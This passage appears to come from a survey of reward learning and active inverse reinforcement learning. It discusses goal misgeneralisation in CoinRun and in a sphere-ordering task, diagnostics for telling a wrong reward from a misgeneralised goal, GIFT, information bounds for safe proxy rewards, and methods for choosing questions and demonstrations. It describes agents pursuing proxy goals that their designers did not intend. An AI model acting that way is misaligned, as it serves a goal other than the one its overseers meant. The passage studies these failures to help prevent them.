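An agent can also fail from a new starting state even when its reward is correct. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but uses them to pursue a goal that coincided with the reward during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had introduced for testing agents on unfamiliar levels. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin earns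 a reward, which is 10 points in this version.

In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was against the wall at the right-hand end. After 200 million training steps, the agent reliably reached it. The experimenters then put the coin in a random accessible place. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging enemies as well as before. Like the robot arm's goals, the coin's position is part of the starting state, so only the starting states had changed.

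"Go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in training, much as "avoid green" and "avoid planted ground" fitted the same map data. But here the ambiguity was in what the policy had learned, since the reward function still rewarded reaching the coin wherever it was. When Langosco and colleagues randomized the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more often at test time.

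The value network, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect, gave its highest estimates near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the experimenters let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases, away from the states with the highest estimates. The policy and the value network had learned different proxies from the same correct reward, so a designer who inspected only the value estimates would have misjudged what the agent would do.

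*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had a correct reward but learned the wrong goal. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it was accompanied by a bot that always followed that order. When the experimenters substituted a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed it and lost more and more points, although its past reward was one of its inputs. When they turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck. This second failure was a lack of skill, and the agent lost fewer points because an agent that does nothing useful in this game usually scores 0 or 1.

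### Telling the failures apart

From outside, a wrong reward, a misgeneralised goal and a missing skill can all look like a robot that does the wrong thing from a new start. Two checks separate them:

1. Take what the agent did and what the person wanted from the same start, and score both under the learned reward. If the agent's behaviour scores higher, the reward is wrong.
2. If the wanted behaviour scores higher, train the agent a little more from that start, on the same reward. An agent that quickly comes right had the skill and was pursuing another goal. An agent that needs almost as much training as a beginner lacked the skill.

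Tien and colleagues used the first check. In the reaching task, the learned reward was 45.0 for the spinning policy and 3.4 for the successful one, so better policy training could not have fixed the agent's behavior. In a simulated running task with the largest dataset, the learned reward was higher for the successful policy (816) than for the failed one (191), and they attributed that failure to policy training. The second check follows Shah and colleagues' provisional definition, under which a system has a capability if a small amount of tuning brings it out.

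The first check can show that a reward is wrong but not that it is right, because it compares only two behaviours. The reward for the reaching task correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but it went wrong on an arm that folded and then spun, which nobody had thought to include. A reward that passes should therefore be tested further by training a new policy on it and repeating the check.

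Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to distinguish a wrong goal from a missing skill that requires no further training. It tests whether a trajectory is better predicted by assuming that the agent is pursuing some goal or that it is following a fixed rule that reacts to whatever is in front of it. They tried it on scripted paths in a 20 × 20 grid. The probability that the path came from a goal-directed agent was 99.99% when it led efficiently to the wrong cell and 7% when it wandered at random after a change of starting position. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

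Asking better questions about the reward can fix only a wrong reward. The designer of CoinRun would say that the coin is worth 10 points no matter how many questions she answered, so the reward would not change. The remedies for a misgeneralised goal change the policy instead. One is to train from more varied starting states. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another, in which an agent kept learning in the test levels without any reward information and came to pursue the coin. An agent that makes a new plan from each starting state, as in the map example, has no trained habits to carry over, so its errors come from its reward or its planner.

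### Carrying a reward to new objects

If the data cannot say which feature matters, general knowledge sometimes can. A person who packs a paintbrush and a sketchbook is probably packing art supplies, and most people would guess that modelling clay belongs in the bag and a toothbrush does not. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, use a language model, GPT-4o, to make such guesses for a robot arm. The person never states the intent. The method works as follows:

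1. The language model receives descriptions of the person's demonstrations alongside default trajectories in the same scenes, such as shortest paths, and writes down what goal would explain the difference.
2. When the robot meets new objects, the model matches each one to a training object that plays the same role under that goal, or marks it as irrelevant.
3. The robot scores possible trajectories with the old reward, as if the matched training objects were in the scene. The reward itself, which comes from maximum-entropy IRL, does not change.

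GIFT was tested on how often its reward picked the better of two trajectories in scenes with unfamiliar objects. The test used four simulated tasks and a pool of more than 50 objects. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on packing a bag and filling a drawer, and by 7% on keeping liquids away from electronics and sweeping paper away from a spill. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or with the same language model but no inferred goal. The last comparison matters most because it suggests that the inferred goal helped beyond the model's general knowledge. In two of the tasks, GIFT was also tested on a physical arm, where it favoured the right objects among small sets of candidates.

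GIFT replaces the accidental biases of the fitting method with the common sense of a language model. On the map, a model that inferred "keep off planted ground" would match T to the old lawn and protect it. But the demonstrations fit "keep off green things" equally well, so the answer still depends on a prior. That prior is probably better for people with ordinary wishes, but people with unusual wishes get the ordinary interpretation too. The language model is prompted to list three possible motives in order of likelihood, but the user is never asked which is right. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't measure its confidence or abstain when unsure, and they propose asking the user questions as future work.

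GIFT also needs a correct list of the objects in the scene. It translates only what the objects are and leaves their positions and movements unchanged, so it can't help when the problem is an object's position, such as a spoon behind someone's head. An accompanying theorem limits how much the translation can change a trajectory's score, provided the reward varies smoothly with the model's measure of similarity. But the theorem measures that change from the learned reward's score for the untranslated scene, which is the score GIFT is meant to correct. It doesn't limit how far the translated score can be from what the person wants.

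### How much information a safe proxy needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer must convey about the true reward before a very capable agent can safely maximise a proxy. In their model, the true reward gives every possible outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer fixes the proxy in advance, and the agent then learns exactly how its environment works and finds the policy with the highest proxy reward.

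They compare two kinds of ignorance. A policy chosen with no information, like a robot with random settings that falls over and lies still, achieves little but does little harm. A highly competent agent that pursues an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world in pursuit of it, and they assume that this is usually much worse. An outcome counts as catastrophic if the true value falls below a threshold V† between the two. To stay at or above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

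I ≥ (1 / p) × D(V†, v).

Here v is roughly the true value that results from competently pursuing an arbitrary goal, with an allowance for how much that value varies. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V† and v, and it grows as v approaches zero. Each outcome has an average chance, across the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these averages. With V† = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p = one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so the designer would have to answer at least 2.3 million questions in advance.

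The division by p reflects the designer's ignorance of the environment. Identifying one safe outcome doesn't help if the agent can't reach it, so the proxy has to rank many alternatives correctly.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions, including that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that knowing one reveals nothing about any other. Reward learning relies on known rewards being informative about unknown ones. In the two-feature example, two numbers determine the reward of every cell, so the theorem does not apply. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups with equal rewards. They argue that the bound can stay just as large, because all the outcomes in a group may be equally hard to reach. This version still assumes that rewards are independent between groups. Their estimate for a coding agent, that describing one outcome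 takes terabytes and that there are millions or billions of outcomes to describe, is illustrative rather than measured.

A third theorem shows that limiting optimisation can help. If some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, then some proxy does better than an uninformed policy however few bits the designer can convey, as long as the agent stays close enough to uninformed behaviour. The theorem does not show how to find that proxy or how tight the limit should be.

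The bound applies to a reward that the designer fixes before the agent knows its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of as it goes along, but they do not analyse how much this would save. The map gives a reason to expect a large saving. Before anyone knows where the agent will start, the designer has to set the right penalty for every cell. Once the agent knows it will start at B, only two routes remain, and it can choose between them after getting one answer about T.

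## Choosing what to ask and how to read the answer

A person can supply the missing fact about T in several ways, and some take her far more effort than others. The learner also has to decide how much to trust her answer.

### Kinds of question

*A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying* (Ijju, 2023) surveys the questions that active learners have asked people. Some ask for labels, comparisons, demonstrations or corrections in ordinary language, and others ask which features matter. Other methods ask people to give the right action in a single state or to choose between reward functions. The table lists the types of question that matter most for new starting states.

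| Question | What the person has to do | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration from a chosen start | Perform the whole task, which is hard on a robot with many joints | Her choices in every state along the way |
| The right action in one state | Judge a single moment, often out of context | Which action is best there, but not by how much |
| A reward label | Grade a state or a step | The reward of that event, even if she would always avoid it |
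| A comparison of two behaviours | Watch both and pick one | Which has the higher return, at most one bit |
| A choice between reward functions | Understand what each would lead to | Anything on which the functions differ |

The map has only one decision, so a demonstration from B, an action at B and a comparison of the two routes all reveal only whether the penalty for crossing T is more than 2. A label reveals the size of the penalty. That would still be useful if someone later added ten steps to the long route, because the agent should then cross T if the penalty is 10 but not if it is 20.

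Labels are less useful when the learner hasn't identified which states to query. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared labels with actions on a grid where the agent had to reach one corner. If only the goal carries a reward, nearly every label is zero, while the right action in almost any state points towards the goal. They concluded that actions are generally more informative unless the reward itself is very informative. T is a favourable case for labels because the learner has already identified the uncertain cell.

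### Three ways to score a question

To compare questions before asking them, a learner needs a model of the person's answers. Let P(y | q, R) be the probability that she gives answer y to question q if R is the true reward. Averaging over the posterior gives a prediction of her answer:

P(y | q) = Σ_R P(R | D) P(y | q, R).

The *entropy* of a set of probabilities, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures its uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

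*Uncertainty sampling*, which Ijju calls the most popular strategy, picks the question whose answer is hardest to predict:

U(q) = H[P(y | q)].

*Expected information gain* is the average fall in uncertainty about the reward:

EIG(q) = H[P(R | D)] − Σ_y P(y | q) H[P(R | D, q, y)].

*Value of information* is the average rise in the return that the agent can expect:

VOI(q) = Σ_y P(y | q) max_π E[V^π | D, q, y] − max_π E[V^π | D].

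Here V^π is the return of policy π averaged over the states where the agent will start, and E averages over the candidate rewards.

Suppose H1, under which crossing T carries a penalty of 10, has a probability of 0.1, and the agent will start at B. If it asks nothing, its best plan is to cross T, which is worth 7.0 on average (0.1 × −2 + 0.9 × 8). If the person first correctly states the penalty for T, the agent can take the better route under either hypothesis, for an average of 7.8 (0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 8). So her answer is worth 0.8, and it removes all 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the reward.

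| Question | Uncertainty of the answer | Information gain | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate the task from A | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| What does crossing T cost? | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.8 |
| Which route from B is better? (with some errors) | 0.74 bits | 0.26 bits | 0.59 |
| Which of these two identical routes is better? | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 |
| What does crossing T cost, if it must be 10 or 20? | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

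The third row assumes a person who almost always picks the long route if H1 is true, but also picks it by mistake 12% of the time if H2 is true. In the last row, the two costs are equally likely. The label shows which is true, but the long route is better in both cases, so the label doesn't change what the agent does.

### Why information gain subtracts the noise

An answer can be hard to predict because the learner doesn't know the reward or because the person would be guessing. Uncertainty sampling treats these alike, so it ranks the question about two identical routes above the label for T, and the error-prone comparison above the label too. Information gain separates them, as an equivalent way of writing it makes clear:

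EIG(q) = H[P(y | q)] − Σ_R P(R | D) H[P(y | q, R)].

The second term is the uncertainty about her answer that would remain even if the learner knew the true reward. For the comparison at B, the difference is 0.736 − 0.475 = 0.261 bits. For two identical routes, it is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that needs to know how fast its user wants it to reach for a plate. If her favourite speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, asking whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1 splits the candidates evenly, but nobody can tell those speeds apart. The popular *volume removal* method, which picks the question whose answer is expected to eliminate the most probability from the candidates, would still favour this one. With two options, its score is highest whenever the predicted answer is fifty-fifty, even if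 that is because the person can't tell the options apart. Bıyık and colleagues prove that asking someone to compare a trajectory with itself achieves the maximum score. They argue that the method had worked in practice because search algorithms tended to settle on some other question before they found that one.

*Asking Easy Questions* also subtracts a penalty, such as the time an answer takes, from each question's information gain, and stops when every question's gain is smaller than its penalty. To use this rule, someone has to decide how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth. Value of information avoids that conversion if the person can say what her time is worth in the same units as the return.

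*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tested the two methods on simulated tasks and with people, including on a physical robot arm. Participants answered 15 questions from each method. Learning was faster with information gain, which also led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

### Where the agent will start

The value of information depends on the starting-state distribution, which is easy to get wrong. If the learner averages over the training starts, every question on the map is worth 0 because the agent has only one route from A. If the agent will start at B once in a hundred episodes, the label for T is worth 0.008 per episode. The information gain is 0.47 bits in every case.

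This makes information gain the easier score to use when nobody knows where the agent will start, though it may favor questions about parameters that never affect a decision. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) found a similar trade-off for agents learning how their environment works rather than what a person wants. Seeking information increased regret when the reward was fixed, but had an advantage when an adversary could choose new goals after seeing the agent's data.

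Value of information also has a weakness if the learner looks only one question ahead. Suppose the person's answers about T are wrong 35% of the time. One answer in favour of H1 raises its probability from 10% to 17%, which is still below the 20% at which the agent should change its route. The answer is therefore worth exactly 0, and a learner that used this score would never ask. Two such answers in a row would raise the probability to 28% and change the route, so the option of asking twice is worth 0.12. Information gain gives the first question a score of 0.024 bits, so a learner that used it would ask that question.

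### Early methods that ask about one state

Lopes, Melo and Montesano introduced active IRL in 2009 with a learner that asks for the right action in a single state. Their method computes the probability of each action under every candidate reward and asks in the state where those probabilities are most uncertain. Bajgar and colleagues constructed a case where this fails. In one state, the first action earns 5 or 7 with equal probability and the second earns 1. The first action is certainly better, but how consistently an error-prone expert would choose it depends on whether it earns 5 or 7, so the state gets an uncertainty score of 1.0 bit. In another state, each action independently earns 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 otherwise. Either action could be better, but the score is only 0.860 bits. The learner therefore asks about the first state, where no answer can improve its policy.

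In 2011 Cohn, Durfee and Singh scored each question by how much its answer should improve the policy, which is a form of value of information. This takes a lot of computation, because the learner has to repeat its inference for every possible answer in every state.

Melo and Lopes used a simpler score. In each state, an action's score is the total probability of the candidate rewards that make it optimal, and the learner asks about the state whose top-scoring action has the lowest score. In their tests, the learner needed about 10 answers to find the true reward in a driving game with 16,875 states, and about 20 in a maze with 900. The maze may have been harder because its only reward was at the goal, so many candidates led to the same behaviour over large areas.

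The size of these environments makes the results look more impressive than they are. The learner only had to pick the true reward from a list of 500 candidates that always included it, which takes less than 9 bits of information. Melo and Lopes point out that if the candidates allow every possible policy, an answer in one state gives no information about any other. The learner then has to ask about every state, and choosing the order makes almost no difference. An active learner can generalise to unfamiliar states only as far as its candidate set connects them to familiar ones.

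### Risk-aware active IRL

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, direct the questions to starting states where the learned policy might do badly. Their algorithm, ActiveVaR, works as follows:

1. Sample reward functions from the posterior, and find the best policy for the most probable one.
2. For each possible starting state, calculate the regret of that policy under every sampled reward.
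3. Sort these regrets and take a high percentile, usually the 95th. This is the state's *value at risk*.
4. Ask for the right action in the state with the highest value at risk, then update the posterior.
5. Repeat until the highest value at risk falls below a threshold ε.

If H1 has probability 0.1, H2 is the most probable reward, so the policy crosses T. Starting from B, the policy's regret is 8 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its value at risk (the 95th percentile of regret) is 8. Starting from A, the value at risk is 0. The algorithm therefore asks at B, even if every demonstration so far began at A. If the penalty for crossing T is known to be either 10 or 20, the value at risk is 0 from every starting state and the algorithm asks nothing, which is also what value of information recommends.

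Using a percentile also means that the algorithm can ignore unlikely but large losses. If H1 had a probability of only 0.04, the value at risk at B would be 0 and the algorithm would stop, however large H1's penalty for crossing T. If that penalty were 1,000, the algorithm would accept a policy with an average regret of about 40. Bajgar and colleagues also point out that the regret from a starting state may come from a decision much later in the episode. If a corridor led to B, every cell in it would have the same value at risk as B, but only a question at B would be useful.

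Brown and colleagues first tested action questions on 8 × 8 grids with 48 random features. ActiveVaR reduced regret faster than random questions or Lopes and colleagues' older method. A smaller example suggests why. After the first question, the older method queried another state beside a blue cell because the person's choice of action there was uncertain. But every route from that side of the grid crossed blue cells, so the answer could make little difference. ActiveVaR instead queried a state beside a yellow cell.

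Brown and colleagues also tested critiques, in which the robot shows a trajectory and the person marks its good and bad parts. An earlier method that maximises information gain learned more from each critique than ActiveVaR did, but it took 866 seconds to choose each one, while ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds. Random questions did nearly as well as ActiveVaR on these grids, which Brown and colleagues attribute to the dense features that made almost any question informative. Active choice helps most when few starting states are informative. In another test, on a grid with a barrier where the agent could start in any state, random questions needed on average 3.45 times more demonstrations than ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case regret below 0.01.

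The closest test to a change of starting state was a table-setting task. A robot had to put a vase in the middle of a table without placing it on anything else, or put a spoon in a bowl. It generated 50 random arrangements of the other objects, chose the one with the highest value at risk for its planned placement, and asked where the item should go. Over 100 trials with simulated answers, the robot placed items more accurately in 200 new arrangements than it did after learning from random questions. The value at risk also stayed above the actual worst error and fell towards it as the robot received more answers.

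That bound makes the stopping rule meaningful. To make ε easier to choose, Brown and colleagues suggest dividing the regret by the best achievable return, so that a threshold of 5% means the policy is probably within 5% of optimal. This works only when the best return is positive, and adding a constant to the reward changes the percentage. The bound also assumes that the posterior is right. It measures risk only across the candidate rewards, so it does not cover a reward that is missing from them.

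Bajgar and colleagues later combined the focus on regret with information gain. Their score, PAC-EIG, measures how much an answer would reveal about whether each of the policy's choices is optimal, nearly optimal or worse. A question that revealed only whether T's penalty is 10 or 20 would score zero. They compared the methods on single-state questions in a 10 × 10 grid with only two possible starting states. A version of PAC-EIG that weighted each state by how often the agent would visit it reached zero regret within 50 questions. ActiveVaR and information gain about the reward did worse, and unweighted PAC-EIG did no better than those two. On an 8 × 8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched the new scores. So the advantage on the first grid seems to have come from knowing where the agent would start.

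### The model of the person

All these calculations depend on P(y | q, R), the model of how the person answers. The standard choice is the Boltzmann model, which extends Ramachandran and Amir's formula for demonstrations to other kinds of answer. The probability of each option is proportional to exp(β × its value), where β is again her reliability. When she compares behaviours, the value of each is its return. With β = 1, she picks the worse of two routes 12% of the time when their returns differ by 2, and 0.03% of the time when they differ by 8. With β = 0.1, the rates are 45% and 31%. Most work in this field, including that of Bajgar and colleagues, assumes that the learner knows β.

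Overestimating a person's reliability does more harm than underestimating it. At the extreme, if the learner assumes the person never errs, one mistake rules out the true reward. Melo and Lopes prove that their method finds the true reward at a predictable rate, but only if the learner assumes a higher error rate than the person's true one. Their formula contains a factor that must be positive. For a person who errs 10% of the time, this factor is 0.375 if the learner assumes 20%, exactly 0 if it assumes 10%, and negative if it assumes 5%. In the first case, with 500 candidate rewards and a favourable set of questions, about 100 answers are enough for 95% confidence. However, assuming more errors makes the learner discard wrong candidates more slowly. The method worked well in their experiments, but the theorem does not cover them because they set the assumed error rate equal to the true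 one.

The Boltzmann model also treats mistakes that lose a lot of reward as almost impossible, but someone who lacks information can easily make them. Suppose the learner gives H1 a probability of 90% and watches a person who starts at B and hasn't heard that T is newly seeded. She crosses it once, discovers the seed, and takes the long route from then on. With β = 1, the single crossing reduces the probability of H1 to 0.3%, and the learner has to see four trips by the long route before it rises above 90% again. A cruder model, in which she errs 5% of the time whatever the stakes, would reduce it only to 32%, and one trip by the long route would restore it to 90%.

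### Demonstrators who are still learning

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still working out what to do. It considers two kinds of demonstrator.

The first is a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss per choice shrinks to zero. The observer can choose good actions by copying her most recent one. With a single state and rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than hers. But the observer can't in general recover the reward, since someone who always chooses the first option might value it far above the others or be indifferent between them all.

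The second kind makes Boltzmann choices using reward estimates that become accurate over time, so the observer can estimate the rewards from how often she chooses each option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the error that shrinks as observations accumulate. But the bound is proportional to 1/κ, where κ is the lowest probability of any action, so it is large when bad actions are rare. If H1 is true and β = 1, she crosses T about once in 3,000 choices. If her own total error grows only as the square root of the number of choices, the bound after 10,000 choices is still above 30 points, three times the penalty the observer is trying to measure.

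These results are mathematical, without experiments, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need exact knowledge of her own values. The results still give a reason to ask about T directly, because the worse an option is, the less a competent person's behaviour shows how bad it is, while a label can give that information at once.

### Noise and the number of questions

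Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, measured how noise affects the number of comparisons a learner needs. Their intended application is wearable robots, where a person tries a setting and says whether she prefers it to the previous one. The learner has to discover both what each setting does to her and which effects she values. All 30 users in the main experiment were simulated, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. A user reversed her true preference 24% of the time when two outcomes differed by 0.02 in reward, 7.9% at a difference of 0.04, and 0.23% at 0.08.

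Predicting 90% of her preferences on new pairs took 958 comparisons with random questions, 563 with information gain, and 413 with a method that looked one step ahead. At two minutes per comparison, even the best method would take almost 14 hours of her time. On pairs that differed by at least 0.08, that method needed only about 50 comparisons, so most of the effort went into close calls, which matter less to her. Noise increased the number of comparisons every method needed, but it also increased the relative advantage of choosing them actively.

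Information gain was not reliably better than choosing questions at random. It needed fewer comparisons when few outcomes might matter, but more when many might. Park and Collins suggest that it selected questions in poorly constrained regions, where the candidate rewards disagreed only because they extrapolated differently. The look-ahead method instead favours questions that reduce uncertainty across a set of feasible settings near the boundary of her preferences. It did no better than information gain at finding the best setting overall. But when the experimenters reused the learned reward under 210 different restrictions on the settings, the look-ahead method's choices were the closest to optimal.

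### When the true reward is not among the candidates

A Bayesian learner can only redistribute probability among the reward functions it started with. Suppose the true penalty for crossing T is 3, while the candidate penalties are still 10 (H1) and 0 (H2). The short route from B is then worth 5 and the long one 6. With β = 1, the person chooses the long route about 73% of the time. If she answers the same comparison 20 times, she might choose the long route 15 times and the short one 5 times.

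Those answers favour H2 by about 1,750 to 1. Under H1, each choice of the short route is so improbable that five of them outweigh the other fifteen answers. The learner becomes almost certain that T carries no penalty and sends the agent across it, although the person chose the other route three times out of four. Since little uncertainty remains, information gain and value at risk both indicate that the learner can stop asking.

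Park and Collins found the same limit in their simulations. When they restricted the learner to rewards that were linear in the outcomes, its error leveled off above 10%, however many questions it asked. A more flexible model kept improving. Leaving out an outcome the user cared about increased the error sharply, while including irrelevant outcomes did only modest harm. Park and Collins recommend keeping any feature that might plausibly matter.

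Widening the candidate set makes each answer less informative about other states. Melo and Lopes's case, where the set allows every policy, is the extreme. A designer can at least check whether the favoured candidate predicts the person's answers. Under H2, the person should choose the long route about 12% of the time, and the chance of 15 or more such answers out of 20 is less than one in a billion. H1 fits even worse, so the answers show that both candidates are wrong.

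## Asking for demonstrations from chosen starting states

Most of the methods in the previous section query one state at a time, which is awkward for some tasks. A driver would find it easier to drive for a minute in a simulator than to give the right steering angle for a hundred unrelated snapshots. The learner can instead choose a starting state and let her drive from there.

### What a whole demonstration would teach

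Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply expected information gain to whole demonstrations. Their learner repeats four steps:

1. Draw a sample of reward functions from the posterior.
2. For each possible starting state, estimate how much a demonstration from there would reduce the uncertainty about the reward.
3. Ask the person to demonstrate from the state with the highest estimate.
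4. Update the posterior on every choice in her demonstration.

The second step is the hard one, because a demonstration can go many different ways. The learner handles this by simulation. It takes a sampled reward r, supposes that this is what the person wants, and generates a demonstration τ that she might then give. It calculates

log₂ [ p(τ | r) / p(τ) ],

where p(τ | r) is the product of the probabilities of her actions under r, and p(τ) is the average of that product over all the sampled rewards. The estimated information gain is the average of this quantity over many simulated demonstrations. The transition probabilities cancel, so the learner can leave them out.

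On the map with two starts, suppose H1 and H2 are equally likely and β = 1. A simulated demonstration from A has probability 1 under both rewards, so the logarithm is 0. From B there are three cases worth counting:

| Simulated demonstration from B | p(τ given r) | p(τ) | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route, if H1 is true | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Short route, if H2 is true | 0.88 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
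| Long route by mistake, if H2 is true | 0.12 | 0.56 | −2.23 |

Weighted by how often each case occurs, the average is 0.72 bits. The learner would ask for a demonstration from B.

With few simulations the estimate is rough, since a single mistaken demonstration can make it too low. Bajgar and colleagues therefore run a few simulations from every starting state, then keep adding more wherever the current estimate plus three times its uncertainty is highest. On a random grid, dividing the simulations evenly among starting states took about twice as many to do as well.

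Whole demonstrations also reduce ActiveVaR's problem with a corridor that leads to B. A demonstration that starts anywhere in the corridor passes through B, so the learner's choice of cell matters little.

### Mud, water, lava and a jail

The main example is a 6 × 6 grid. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode, and an ordinary cell gives −1. Other cells are mud, water or lava. The learner is given each cell's type but must learn the penalties for these three types, given only that each is between 0 and 100. The bottom-left cell is a "jail" with a negative reward, and the agent can never leave it.

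Over 10 random sets of penalties, information gain left less uncertainty about the reward than random starts did, and it led to better policies. A method that Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed in 2023, the only earlier one Bajgar and colleagues knew of for choosing whole demonstrations, failed completely. It scores a demonstration by adding up how hard each of the person's actions is to predict. In the jail all five actions are equally pointless, so each action taken is as unpredictable as it can be and adds about 2.3 bits. At the experiment's 15-step limit, a demonstration from the jail scores about 35 bits, so the method chose it every time even though it teaches nothing.

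This repeats, at every step, the mistake of asking someone to compare a route with itself. A designer could fix this grid by ruling out the jail, but a milder form of the problem also appeared on a random 7 × 7 grid, where the method beat random starts at first and then levelled off. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that by then much of the remaining unpredictability came from the person's own randomness.

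Whether to ask for a whole demonstration depends on how much effort it takes the demonstrator. The learner gained more information from one demonstration than from one answer about a single state. But demonstrations averaged 8.8 steps, and the learner gained more from that many separate answers than from one demonstration, because it could choose every state. On the mud, water and lava grid, a single answer was almost as informative as a whole demonstration, since nearly all the information lay in a few decisions.

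### Aiming for a good policy

PAC-EIG, which the previous section introduced, scores a demonstration by what it would reveal about mistakes in the current policy. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A policy meets this standard if its regret reaches ε with posterior probability at most δ.

Scoring a starting state by how much a demonstration would reveal about the regret can fail, as an example from Bajgar and colleagues shows. In it, the policy takes a safe action worth 0. Of two other actions, one is worth 50 and the other −100, and the learner doesn't know which is which. The regret is certainly 50, so the score is zero, even though one demonstration could improve the return by 50.

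PAC-EIG avoids this by considering each alternative action separately. For every state s and action a, it asks how much better a would be than the policy's choice:

max{0, Q⋆(s, a) − Q⋆(s, π(s))}.

It sorts the result into one of three classes: zero, less than (1 − γ)ε, or at least (1 − γ)ε. The score is the expected information about these classes. The threshold has a simple reason. If the policy loses less than (1 − γ)ε at every step, its total discounted loss is less than

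(1 − γ)ε × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε,

wherever the episode begins. A policy that passes in every state is therefore good from every start, including those that nobody planned for.

Bajgar and colleagues prove that the learner will get there. As long as no policy meets the standard, some state remains where one answer is expected to bring at least this much information:

δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S|),

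where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The proof has three steps:

1. If no policy meets the standard, there is a state where the current policy has a probability of at least δ/|S| of losing (1 − γ)ε or more.
2. While learning, the policy always takes the action most likely to be optimal. In that same state, its action is therefore optimal with a probability of at least 1/|A|.
3. The person would behave differently in these two cases, so watching her helps to tell them apart.

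Since the learner's initial uncertainty is finite and each answer removes at least a minimum amount on average, the learner can't keep asking questions forever. It also can't get stuck in a jail. But the theorem is useless for predicting how many questions the learner will need. With 100 states, five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and both ε and δ at 0.1, the bound is about 9 trillion questions. In the experiment with those settings, the version of PAC-EIG that weights states by how often the agent visits them met the standard by question 50. Bajgar and colleagues don't claim that the bound is tight.

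They repeated the test on the grid with the jail. Both PAC-EIG and information gain about the reward led to an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs, while Kweon and colleagues' method again learned nothing useful.

The weighted version of PAC-EIG gives little weight to a state that the agent is unlikely to reach, so it may leave a mistake there. The unweighted version protects against unexpected starts, but it learned more slowly on the grid with two starting states. A designer who can't say where the agent will begin will probably need more demonstrations.

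### Changing the task as well as the start

A demonstration from B shows only whether the penalty for crossing T is more than 2. A learner that can also change the task can find out how large the penalty is. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a person whose underlying wishes stay the same from task to task, while the starting-state distribution, the dynamics and a known task reward may change. For instance, a driver wants to be considerate whether she is parking or overtaking.

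Suppose the penalty for T lies between 0 and 16. The learner offers a bonus of 6 for crossing, so a person at B will take the short route only if the penalty is less than 8. Her choice halves the range. The learner then adjusts the bonus and asks again, and after four demonstrations the range is 1 wide. Amin and colleagues do this for every state at once. In each state, the person can stay put or move to a reference state worth 0, and episodes begin in the other states with equal probability. The number of demonstrations needed for an accuracy of ε grows only as log(1/ε), however many states there are.

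The count is less impressive than it sounds, because each "demonstration" is a complete record of how often the person would visit each state, averaged over all the starting states. With 100 states, she would have to perform the task from 99 of them to provide a single demonstration.

In their second setting the learner has no say over the tasks. It proposes a policy for each one, and the person demonstrates only if that policy loses more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains every reward still possible, and it plans for the reward at the centre. Each mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner fits a new one around the rest. With d reward parameters, it makes at most

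2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

mistakes. For ten parameters and ε = 0.1 that is about 1,065. No method can avoid making a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε) in the worst case.

The bound limits how many mistakes the robot makes, but not when it makes them. The robot could start at A every day for a year without a mistake, then make its first one on the day it starts at B. The person has to notice the mistake, and by then the robot has already damaged the lawn.

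Amin and colleagues have the person correcting the agent demonstrate from the state where it made its mistake. If she started the task again from the beginning, she might never reach that state, and her demonstration would not show what to do there. Chance would also make the two attempts harder to compare. This is a simple way to choose starting states without a posterior or a score, as long as someone is watching and can recognise a bad action.

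### Designing environments

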